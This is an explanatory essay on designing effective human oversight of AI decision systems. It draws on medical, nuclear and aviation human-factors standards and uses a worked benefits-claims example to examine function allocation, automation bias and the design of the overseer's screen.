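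Strigini and Gadala nonetheless think it plausible that the standards have reduced risks to patients, and they note that the standards mention most of these problems somewhere. Researchers don't agree on the remedies, and many of the documents already run to more than 100 pages. The criticism is also slightly unfair to the definition of use error, which attributes such errors to mismatches involving the user, the task and the environment as well as the interface.

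Most of the critique still applies to the standard itself. The 2020 amendment, which addresses stress and teamwork, answers only a small part of it. In 2026, a research team led from Dresden again found that existing regulatory requirements only partly address human-factors risks in AI devices. However, the amount of guidance around the standard has changed.

### What the newer documents add, and where

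*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by people from Benkana Interfaces, the Johner Institut, Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare and Stryker, looks for the points in IEC 62366-1 where AI affects safe use and adds a step-by-step guide to identifying, evaluating and mitigating use-related risks. The international standards bodies have since started work on a third part of the standard, IEC TS 62366-3, with the same aim. Its stated purpose in BSI's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices* matches the paper's summary almost word for word, so the project probably grew out of the paper. According to BSI, the document will contain no requirements and is not intended for regulatory purposes. DIN's listing under the same title describes it as a committee draft, with a start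 date of 3 August 2026.

The most detailed official text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025 and still not final. The FDA put it on a lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026 and has now made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will only be a recommendation.

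The FDA draft extends the definition of users in the use specification to include the people who interpret the output and the administrators who decide how to deploy the device. It also calls for a description of every setting that users can change, who may change it and how it could affect decisions. The manager at the benefits agency who sets the score above which the system recommends refusal is therefore a user. If she lowers that score and the number of recommendations doubles to 500, each caseworker has half as much time to check each one, even though the caseworkers' screen has not changed.

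The list of possible use errors also grows. *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) explains that the FDA expects manufacturers to analyse missing, unclear and misunderstood information, relying on the system too much or too little, and automation bias. *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mathias et al., NEJM AI, 2026) covers a broader set of seven risks. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* summarises them as misread outputs, misplaced trust, automation bias, loss of skill, stress caused by the technology, errors related to system changes or different operating modes, and "indication creep", in which people start using a system for purposes beyond its original scope.

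Two of these fit the agency well. A caseworker who has spent a year only confirming recommendations may no longer be able to assess a claim from scratch, so she is less likely to notice a wrong recommendation. The agency might also start using the scores to choose people for fraud investigations, which the use specification ruled out.

The main addition at the hazard step is ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. The final vote on it closed in November 2025, and it then moved towards publication. The guide covers risks from data management, unwanted bias, training and testing, among other sources, and its annexes give example hazards and explain bias (ISO, 2025). It doesn't change the requirements of ISO 14971, but it brings the model's own errors into the risk file. A provider that uses it alongside the usability standard is less likely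 to overlook the 80 wrongful refusals because each of two teams leaves them to the other.

The risk controls Henry and Forton mention include displaying the system's confidence and requiring users to check its work when confidence falls below a threshold. These controls only help if confidence drops when the system is wrong. If the model is highly confident about a false recommendation, the rule doesn't trigger a check, and the caseworker may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that none is needed. Mathias and colleagues also recommend monitoring after release and safe fallback options in case the system fails.

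### Scenarios for errors that nobody can list

All these additions still depend on someone describing what could go wrong. An analyst can do this fairly completely for an infusion pump, which has a limited number of keys and settings. Developers fit a learned system to past data instead of writing rules that an analyst could go through, and even trained specialists may find it difficult to interpret the reasons for a particular result.

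There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. A claim form with only 20 yes-or-no questions would allow 1,048,576 different sets of answers. At 10,000 claims a week, the agency would need about two years to receive that many, even if no two were alike, and real forms also contain amounts, dates and scanned documents. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA, in its discussion paper on generative AI, considers it impractical to test every conceivable input and is exploring whether to assess such devices for competence, much as medicine assesses doctors.

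Oversight does not require a list of every input that produces an error. A caseworker needs to recognise kinds of error, and the company can build its scenarios from three shorter lists:

- Error classes: the system recommends refusing an entitled person, fails to flag an ineligible one, or gives a right recommendation for a wrong reason, which could leave the claimant appealing against the wrong point.
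- Affected subgroups: self-employed people, people who filled in the form in a second language, or parents who share custody.
- Input conditions: a missing document, an illegible scan, a one-off payment that looks like regular income, or a rule that changed after the company trained the model.

These lists give 36 combinations. The standard allows the company to choose among them by severity for the final test. For each one, the company should check whether the claim file contains anything that would reveal the error. If it does, the company can test whether caseworkers find it. Otherwise, no screen design will help, and the company has to improve the model, collect another document or stop making recommendations for such claims.

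The usability standard leaves likelihood out of the selection, but with a learned system the company can estimate part of it in advance. The probability that an entitled person is wrongly refused is the probability that the system recommends refusal multiplied by the probability that a caseworker accepts that recommendation. The company can estimate the first probability from test data if it has enough claims from each subgroup, but it needs tests with people to estimate the second.

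The estimated risk depends greatly on which claims the company counts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people who filled in the form in a second language, and 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations fall on them. Those 60 errors are only 0.6% of all claims. But if 2% of this group is ineligible, as in the agency as a whole, the other 980 are entitled, and the system wrongly recommends refusal for 6.1% of them.

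Any list of subgroups for which the system may be wrong will be incomplete. The FDA draft describes AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but "sometimes unforeseeable" way, for all or part of the intended population. The analysis should therefore include an error of unknown origin, where the caseworker notices only that something is odd and needs a way to report it.

### When the harm is not an injury

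The wrong recommendations to people writing in a second language show why it matters that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as the injury and damage that ISO 14971 deals with.

The form asks for monthly income and for the last three payslips. Some applicants misunderstand the question and enter the total of all three, so a person who earns 1,200 euros a month appears to earn 3,600, and the system recommends refusal. If caseworkers accept 80% of wrong recommendations regardless of the claimant, 48 of the 980 entitled people in this group lose their benefit, or 4.9%. Among the 8,820 other entitled claimants, 32 do, or 0.4%. The system's recommendations are still correct for 98.5% of all claims, counting the 50 ineligible people it missed as errors.

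A risk analysis based on individual cases would find 80 wrongful refusals of roughly equal severity. It would miss the unequal treatment, which appears only when someone compares groups. The caseworkers could miss it too. Each of them gets about 12 of the 60 wrong recommendations in a week, and one who doesn't open the payslips may conclude that people who write in a second language make more false claims. The company therefore needs a second kind of entry in its risk file for harms like this, and the agency needs a report that compares the groups.

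General AI standards do not provide a ready-made measure either. ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk in any sector, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO notes that this definition suits organisational or business risk management. Under it, a wrongful refusal could look like a success for an agency whose main objective is to cut spending.

The FDA's discussion paper has a more useful starting point. It suggests rating generative AI devices on two axes, one for how much the device does on its own and one for the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The second axis avoids the question of whether anyone made a use error. For the claims system, it could look like this:

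| Level | Consequence of relying on a wrong refusal | Can a successful appeal repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment arrives a few days late | Yes |
| 2 | The payment arrives weeks late, and the household borrows or goes without | Mostly |
| 3 | The household falls into rent arrears or loses a linked entitlement, such as free school meals | Partly |
| 4 | The household loses its home, or someone's health suffers permanently | No |

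The scale still treats the loss of a right as only a loss of money. One possible correction is to start the scenario at level 3 or higher if wrong refusals fall much more often on a group that discrimination law protects, even if the agency pays everyone back within a week. Language is not always a protected characteristic in itself, but people who write in a second language will often belong to ethnic minorities. The company would have to define "much more often", perhaps as twice the rate for everyone else, and any such figure is somewhat arbitrary. In the example, the rate is about 13 times as high.

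Some lawyers will object to any scale, because rating violations of rights invites people to trade them off. The objection is strong when a company uses the rating to decide whether a risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, which is defensible in medicine because the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit. In the agency, faster decisions benefit the staff and other claimants, but the families who are wrongly refused get nothing. The company still needs some ranking, since it cannot test everything at once. It could use the scale to decide which scenarios to test and fix first, and rely on discrimination and social security law to determine which risks are acceptable.

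The risk file entry could then read: "Applicants writing in a second language enter three months' income as one month's. The system recommends refusal. The payslips reveal the error, but caseworkers rarely open them. Level 3." Following the standard's order of priority, the company would first change the form to ask for the amount on each payslip. The company could then make the program withhold its recommendation whenever the payslips and the stated income differ, and show the payslips beside the remaining recommendations. The caseworkers would only have to catch the errors that get past the first two measures.

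## Dividing tasks between the person and the system

After the change to the form and the automatic payslip check, the caseworkers still have to catch the remaining wrong recommendations. Whether they can depends on what other work the design leaves them. Human-factors engineers divide the work through function allocation, deciding for each task whether a person does it, the machine does it or the two share it. The usability standard for medical devices largely assumes that this division has already been made, while nuclear regulation treats it as a separate step with its own review.

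### How the US nuclear regulator reviews the division

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies NUREG-0711, NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, when a company wants to build or modify a nuclear plant. Revision 3, from November 2012, is the latest that NRC lists. It is guidance for reviewers and does not bind applicants. It has twelve elements, in this order:

- Planning and analysis: management of the programme, a review of operating experience, functional analysis and allocation, task analysis, staffing and qualifications, and the treatment of important human actions, meaning those that matter most to safety.
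- Design: the interface, the procedures and the training.
- Verification and validation: checks on the finished design, ending with a test of the whole control room and its crew.
- Implementation and operation: a check that the plant matches the tested design, then monitoring of how people perform in it.

Six of the twelve elements come before anyone designs a screen. An applicant can also submit its method for an element before doing the work. The staff accept the method if it covers everything necessary, knowledgeable engineers would get consistent results from it, and someone can check those results afterwards. Nobody will review the claims company's method in advance, since the company does its own conformity assessment. Writing the method down first would still stop it from choosing a division of work for convenience and justifying it later.

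Functional analysis starts from the plant's goals, such as protecting the public. Engineers split each goal into functions, such as removing heat from the reactor, and then split those into processes, systems, and finally single components, such as a relief valve. For each high-level function, the applicant identifies its purpose and the signs that show when it is needed, when it is available, when it is operating, when it is achieving its purpose, and when it can stop.

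The fifth of these causes trouble for the claims system. In a reactor, operators can tell that a cooling function is working when the water level returns to normal. But when the claims system recommends refusing an entitled family, nothing on the caseworker's screen indicates the mistake, and the first sign may be an appeal weeks later. The company should discover this at the analysis stage, because nobody can monitor a function that gives no sign of success or failure.

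Next, the applicant assigns each function to one of five levels of automation.

| Level in NUREG-0711 | What it would mean for refusing a claim |
|---|---|
| Manual control | A caseworker decides without the system |
| Shared operation | The system compares the documents, and a caseworker decides |
| Operation by consent | The system refuses the claim once a caseworker has approved the refusal |
| Operation by exception | The system refuses on its own, except in predefined cases such as households with children |
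| Fully automatic | The system refuses every claim it considers ineligible |

NRC gives reasons for choosing one level over another. Automation suits tasks that need very fast responses, constant repetition or very precise control. For example, operators are unlikely to notice that a pump has stopped and respond within seconds. People suit tasks that need human knowledge and judgement. Another reason to give people tasks is to keep them involved, so that they know what is going on and don't get bored. Applicants can also cite operating experience, regulation, feasibility and cost, but they have to document the basis for every allocation.

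Two further criteria matter for oversight. The applicant must count the duties that automation creates, such as monitoring it, detecting its failures and taking over. The applicant must also add up all the tasks it has allocated to people, because tasks that look reasonable alone can be impossible together.

Task analysis and staffing supply the numbers for that sum. The applicant writes a narrative of each task and identifies the information and controls it requires, the time it takes, how many people it needs and what they must know. The applicant then assigns the tasks to jobs. It can start with the staffing of an earlier plant, but it has to revise that staffing as the analysis progresses and cover both normal and abnormal conditions.

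Suppose a proper check of a recommended refusal takes 20 minutes: the caseworker opens the documents, compares them with the form, decides and writes down the reason. For 250 recommendations, that is 5,000 minutes a week. Five caseworkers have 11,250 minutes between them, before breaks and sick leave, which leaves 38 seconds for each of the other 9,750 claims. If a manager lowers the threshold and the system recommends 500 refusals, only eight seconds remain for each of the other claims. The caseworkers will probably shorten the 20-minute checks rather than spend so little time on the rest.

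### Lists, levels and ironies

The idea of assigning each task to whoever does it better dates back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, working on air traffic control, listed what people and machines are each good at. They listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at fast and forceful responses, repetition, and doing many things at once. NRC's reasons for automating a function still resemble the list, but its division is less clear for learned systems, which recognise patterns, a task the list gave to people. The list also leaves out the monitoring that people must do after a machine takes over a task.

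*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each type to a different degree. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-point scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves. One step higher, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts.

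The distinction is useful in the claims system, which can automate the reading of every form and payslip, tedious work with a low risk to claimants, and still leave every refusal to a caseworker. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how a given degree of automation affects the person, for instance their workload and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

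*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation affects the operator. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also takes on the new tasks of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator may need them when the situation is already abnormal. The most reliable automation may therefore require the most operator training.

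One of her ironies applies almost directly to AI. If a computer decides faster than a person, or uses more information, the person cannot check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A caseworker asked whether a score of 0.97 is right is in this position. The company can avoid this by asking the caseworker instead to decide from the documents whether the claimant is entitled.

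Bainbridge wrote about industrial processes that run for hours without needing anyone. Claims, by contrast, arrive constantly, so caseworkers will stay in practice if the design leaves them enough claims to decide from scratch.

### The aviation agency's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, built its classification of AI applications on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and added a scale of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, has six levels:

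| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | What the designer must consider for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to acquire and analyse information | Full | Existing rules for interface design |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Explanations that support the choice |
| 2A | Decides or acts, but the user can check and override everything | Full | Feedback on what the AI has decided or done, and criteria for dividing roles and tasks |
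| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence | Partial | Shared awareness of the situation, and tasks that the two can redistribute as they work |
| 3A | Acts on its own, and the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Not covered in this issue |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None | Not covered in this issue |

A system that suggests a diversion route belongs to 1B. One that configures the aircraft for landing belongs to 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that can renegotiate tasks with the pilot belongs to 2B. A person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert is working at 3A.

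From level 1B upwards, explanations should be understandable, relevant, timely, valid and suitably detailed. The amount of detail is a trade-off, because an explanation takes effort to process during the operation. A caseworker with 38 seconds for a claim can't read a page of reasons.

Applicants must list the end users, their roles and their expected expertise, and identify the tasks each performs with the system. They then write a concept of operations that describes who does what in each scenario, the conditions under which the system may operate, and what happens when it does not perform as expected. End-user representatives should take part from planning to approval.

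The claims system is at level 1B because the caseworker chooses and the system only recommends. The level does not show whether caseworkers catch wrong recommendations, and they accept 80 of 100 despite having full authority to reject them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

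EASA also classifies a system by the highest level that any of its tasks reaches. If the agency let the system pay claims without anyone checking them, the whole system would probably count as 3B, although refusals would still be at 1B. This rule prevents a manufacturer from understating what its product can do. NRC's practice of choosing a level for each function is more useful for deciding who should do what.

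The European rules are still developing. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They are meant to prepare the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. On 3 June 2026, the agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds Level 3, where the user may supervise from a distance or be absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. The agency accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

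Other regulators are working on their own scales. ONR (2026), a March paper on the website of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, proposes autonomy levels for AI and lists factors that affect the level of human oversight. EASA's own September paper already has a Level 0, for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. A provider that states a level should therefore always name the scale.

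### When nobody knows the system's limits

All these methods assume the designer knows how well the machine performs each function. Engineers can usually measure a pump's maximum flow, and the pump will deliver about the same flow tomorrow. But a learned system can handle most claims very well and handle others badly, even when they look similar to a caseworker.

In the agency example, the accuracy of the recommendations to refuse differs widely between groups. Overall, 60% of the 250 recommendations are right, but 60 of the 100 wrong ones concern people who filled in the form in a second language. If the system finds three quarters of the 20 ineligible people in this group, as it does overall, its recommendations for the group are right in 15 of 75 cases (20%), compared with 135 of 175 (77%) for everyone else. Showing a caseworker the recommendations might be defensible at 77% accuracy,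 but at 20% most of the suggestions she sees would be wrong.

EASA deals with limits of this kind by requiring applicants to define an operational domain, meaning the conditions under which the system should work, such as ranges of weather or locations. Applicants must also be able to detect when inputs drift from those conditions. This works if the system can measure the limit. For example, the company could exclude self-employed claimants because the form asks about employment.

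A language rule would be a poor limit because sorting people by language could itself be discriminatory, and language isn't the cause of the error. The company can instead withhold recommendations where income and payslips disagree, but only because someone has already traced the errors to the payslip question. No such rule exists for errors that nobody has explained yet, and each new version of the model can change where they occur. The documented basis for an allocation therefore has to include the model version and the groups the company tested.

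### Do people and AI do better together?

Designers who have the system recommend and the person decide hope that the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

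On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), and the combinations still beat people working alone. Results were worse for decisions than for creating content. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

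A plausible explanation for the last finding is that a person who is better at the task overall is probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who is worse at the task overrules good advice and accepts bad advice.

The systems in these experiments are old, so the average loss may not apply to current ones. But a trial published after the meta-analysis's search showed a similar pattern with a stronger model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The cases were written, and real patients are harder to summarise for a model.

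As of March 2026, the conditions for effective oversight were not yet understood, and overseers could introduce errors and biases of their own, according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They define oversight as a deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three increasingly demanding ways. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

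Article 14 describes the first two. Nothing in it requires synergy, and a provider that aimed only for synergy in accuracy could make the claimants worse off. Take the 250 recommended refusals again, and suppose that the same caseworkers, deciding the same claims without seeing a recommendation, make 155 correct decisions:

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Entitled families refused | Ineligible people paid |
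|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Caseworkers with the system | 160 | 80 | 10 |
| Caseworkers alone | 155 | 30 | 65 |

The combination is more accurate than either alone, but it refuses 50 more entitled families than the caseworkers do on their own. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment, which the company has to decide before it compares the results.

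### An allocation for the benefits agency

To show that an allocation meets Article 14(3), the company needs evidence of what goes wrong and how badly, of what a person can still stop, and of whether the people have enough time. One possible allocation for the agency is this:

| Task | Who does it | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting missing documents | The system, by a fixed rule | Tests with incomplete claims, showing that nobody can refuse one before the deadline |
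| Paying complete claims with no recommendation | The system, with a random sample for a senior caseworker | The share of wrong payments |
| Claims where income and payslips disagree, and those from self-employed people | A caseworker, with no recommendation | The caseworkers' own error rate and time per claim |
| Other possible refusals | The system recommends, and a caseworker decides from the documents | Accuracy for each subgroup, and a comparison of system, caseworkers and both |
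| Sending a refusal | The system, once a caseworker consents | A test showing that caseworkers can withdraw a letter |
| Comparing refusals between groups | The system counts, and a senior caseworker interprets | Tests with a planted difference between groups |
| Working without the system after a stop | Caseworkers, under a rule agreed in advance | A staffing plan for such a week |

The biggest change is automatic payment, which would require revising the use specification because it has a caseworker make every decision. On the figures above, the system would wrongly pay 50 of 9,750 claims, or about 0.5%. To check this rate, experienced caseworkers could decide 1,500 past claims without seeing the system's output. If they found eight wrong payments, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take one person 500 hours, or about 13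 weeks. Wrong payments can also harm households, because the agency may demand the money back after they have spent it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal duties. Caseworkers who decide single claims provide real-time oversight. Comparing refusals between groups is systemic oversight, and the senior caseworker needs the time and authority to do it.

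At 20 minutes a claim, five caseworkers can properly decide about 560 claims a week. If 250 of these are proposed refusals and 100 are sampled payments, about 210 remain for conflicting documents, self-employed claimants and other claims that need a person. The company cannot hire staff for the agency, but it can publish the 20-minute figure, explain how it measured it, and make the system hold back new recommendations when they would take the week's total above what the caseworkers can check.

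## Displays that show what the automation is doing

A caseworker can check a proposed refusal in twenty minutes only if she can see what the system has done with the claim. Article 14(4) doesn't specify what her screen should show. Aviation and nuclear regulators have been much more specific, partly because trained crews have misunderstood automation that was working as designed.

### What cockpit rules demand

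CS 25.1302 is one of the specifications by which EASA certifies large aeroplanes. It dates from 2007 and covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a counterpart in May 2013, partly to remove differences between US and European rules, according to FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The two texts make nearly the same four demands:

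- Information and controls: the crew must have what its tasks require, in a clear form, at a suitable level of precision, and as quickly as the task demands.
- Behaviour: whatever the equipment does that matters to the crew must be "predictable and unambiguous".
- Intervention: the crew must be able to step in, in a way that suits the task.
- Errors: as far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew to manage the errors that regulators can reasonably expect in service.

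The guidance published with the European rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, defines a system's behaviour as predictable if a qualified crew can remember enough about how it will respond in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. Pilots need to know what the system is doing and why, but not its internal logic. A display for automation should show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it will do next. It should also show any change of state, and the crew's own entries so that pilots can catch their mistakes.

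A reading with too many digits is harder to read and suggests that the task requires more accuracy than it does. A score of 0.8037 presents a caseworker with the same problem, since the last two digits make no difference to her decision.

EASA also requires applicants to state which assessments, decisions and actions the crew will base on a display. Claiming that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, because situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, and different displays support it in different ways. A provider that describes its dashboard as "supporting human oversight" should likewise have to state which assessments, decisions and actions people will base on it.

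EASA's order of preference for dealing with errors is almost the reverse of the medical device standard's. Its cockpit guidance puts helping the crew detect and recover from errors first, and guards, interlocks and confirmation steps last. Too many guards could stop a pilot from shutting down an engine in time, and crews find ways around protections that annoy them every day. Caseworkers rarely have to act within seconds, so the first reason hardly applies to them, but the second does. If a confirmation box appears on every refusal, they will soon click through it out of habit.

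The US rule, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, excludes malicious and reckless acts, while the European rule assumes that the crew acts in good faith. EASA adds that a deliberate error can still be in good faith if a poorly designed procedure encouraged it. By that reasoning, a designer would have to consider a caseworker who skips the payslips because opening them takes eleven clicks.

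### Overviews, normal ranges and trends

NUREG-0711 has a companion, NUREG-0700 (*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*), which NRC reviewers use to assess the displays themselves. The latest revision dates from July 2020. Its criteria are not binding, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

Under several criteria, operators should be able to judge the plant's overall state at a glance, without searching through screens. People check information less often when they have to search for it, and they may not investigate highly reliable automation at all because it so rarely fails. An overview display should therefore show both major changes and small ones that have not yet triggered an alarm. One example is the Safety Parameter Display System, which helps operators determine a plant's safety status during an emergency and also runs in normal operation (NRC's *Safety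 Parameter Display System (SPDS)* describes its purpose).

Other criteria make single readings easier to interpret. A tank level of 62% means little by itself. If the display marks the normal level of 70% and the lower limit of 50%, and a trend graph shows a steady fall over the past hour, the operator can see that something is wrong and roughly how long she has before the level reaches the limit.

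Displays should also distinguish what someone has commanded from what has happened. After an operator commands a valve to close, the screen should show whether it has closed, since the command may have failed. The benefits agency's display should likewise use different messages for "withdrawal requested" and "letter stopped".

ISA-101, a 2015 standard on operator displays in the process industries, organises screens into four levels. The top level gives an overview of everything one operator is responsible for. The second is for controlling a process unit, the third gives more detail on particular equipment, and the fourth is for diagnosis. The agency could follow the same pattern. The senior caseworker's overview would show recommended refusals by district and group against their normal range, and she could go from an unusual figure to the claims behind it.

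### How a crew misread a working autothrottle

Mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about which operating mode the automation is in. The US rule on autopilots, quoted in a human-factors guide from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013), requires designers to minimise confusion about how the system behaves.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact with Seawall* (2014).

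The aircraft was too high, and the pilot wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called "flight level change", which flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In this situation, this also switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain the chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed at all.

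The pilot went on flying as if the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The target speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft slowed to well below it. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the autothrottle's change to HOLD. They recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The instrument panel displayed the word HOLD throughout, but the automation was not predictable to the pilot, who did not know that pulling the levers back would also end the speed control. Under the NRC's guidelines, when a mode changes, the interface should explain how the new mode alters what the automation does and what the user now has to do. HOLD names the mode but doesn't explain that the pilots must now control the speed themselves.

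The display was only one factor in the accident. The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. The contributing factors included fatigue, inadequate training, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately. Regulators certified the 777 in 1995, long before CS 25.1302 existed, so the accident doesn't show whether the newer rule would have prevented it.

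An empty recommendation field in the claims system can cause the same confusion. The system may have scored the claim and found no reason to refuse it, withheld its recommendation because income and payslips disagree, or never scored the claim because the server was down. A caseworker who reads all three as "no problem found" is making the Asiana pilot's mistake. "Not checked: income and payslips disagree. You decide from the documents" would be a better label than "Withheld" because it tells her what to do.

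### Four things for the overseer's screen

These principles lead to four requirements for an AI interface.

| What the overseer needs to see | Principle behind it | On the caseworker's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Operating status | Show the current mode, and announce changes and what they mean | Whether the system has scored the claim, withheld its recommendation or stopped working |
| Input quality | Show which inputs the automation uses and how good they are | The income the system has read, beside the payslip it came from, with a mark on illegible or missing pages |
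| Tested range | Warn when conditions lie outside those in which the automation is reliable | How many similar claims the company tested, and the share the system got right |
| Recent performance | Show trends against normal values | The share of recommendations that proved right in a monthly sample |

Operating status includes settings that someone else controls. If a manager lowers the threshold for recommending refusal, the caseworkers should hear about the change beforehand and again when it takes effect, as the NRC recommends for automatic mode changes. They also need to know that a larger share of the refusal recommendations will probably be wrong.

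Input quality matters because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. In the NRC's example, operators may not notice a leaking tank as long as the automation can pump in enough water to keep the level normal. Similarly, a claims system that replaced a missing payslip with the average income of similar applicants would produce an ordinary score that didn't show the payslip was missing. Poor inputs can also cause the automation to act wrongly, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where a faulty sensor led the aircraft to push its nose down.

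The NRC suggests a colour code for the tested range. Green means that the situation matches the conditions the automation was built for, yellow that it deviates from them, and red that operators can no longer rely on the automation. The company could calculate a similar code from its test data. A claim from a seasonal worker with two employers might resemble only six claims in the tests, which would justify yellow.

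A green mark only shows that the company has tested similar cases, though, and the results may have been poor. Claims from people writing in a second language are common enough to be well within the tested range, but only 20% of the recommendations to refuse them were right before the company fixed the payslip question. The screen should therefore show the test result along with the number of claims.

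Recent performance is the easiest of the four to get wrong. The rate at which caseworkers accept recommendations is a misleading measure, though an obvious one because the system already records it. In the earlier example, they accepted 220 of 250 recommendations, or 88%, although only 60% were right. A graph of acceptance would have made the system look healthy, and the rate could even have risen as caseworkers became more careless.

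A useful accuracy figure requires someone to decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation. A senior caseworker who did this for 50 recommended refusals a month, at 20 minutes each, would spend about 17 hours a month on it. If she found that 30 of the 50 were right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so a single month's sample couldn't reveal a fall of ten percentage points. The graph should show this range, or she will react to chance variation.

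### Where a learned system breaks the rules

A pilot can learn what the modes of an autothrottle do because there are only a handful. The claims system also has only a few operating states, but it will spend nearly all its time in one of them, so its label could read "scoring" for good and bad recommendations alike. The bad ones come from how the model responds to particular claims, and nobody has divided those responses into modes that a caseworker could learn.

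Predictability in EASA's sense also becomes difficult. The system may recommend refusing only one of two claimants whose monthly incomes differ by five euros. A legal income limit has the same effect, but the caseworker knows the limit. With a learned system, she can't tell which difference mattered or whether it should have. Systems that generate text can even give different answers when run twice on the same input.

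The company could detect some of this instability by rescoring each claim with slightly changed figures, such as an income 1% higher and 1% lower. It could then withhold the recommendation if the result changes. But a wrong recommendation can also be stable. The applicant who entered three months' income as one month's appears to earn 3,600 euros a month, and a change of 36 euros either way doesn't alter the recommendation.

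The output also looks the same when it is wrong. A failed pump produces a flow of zero, which operators recognise as abnormal, but the sentence "The applicant's income of 3,600 euros exceeds the limit" is equally clear and grammatical whether the figure is right or three times too high. For errors that equipment can't sense, the cockpit guidance is that designers should arrange the information pilots already look at so that an error becomes visible, for instance by making all the engine needles point the same way in normal operation. The equivalent for the claims system is to put the figure it has read directly beside the payslip, which doesn't require the system to detect its own error.

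It does require the caseworker to look. In the *Automation* chapter of its human-factors design standard, the FAA, like the NRC, asks designers to keep users actively involved. A caseworker who types in the monthly income from the payslip before seeing the system's figure would be more likely to notice the mismatch than one who only has to glance at two numbers.

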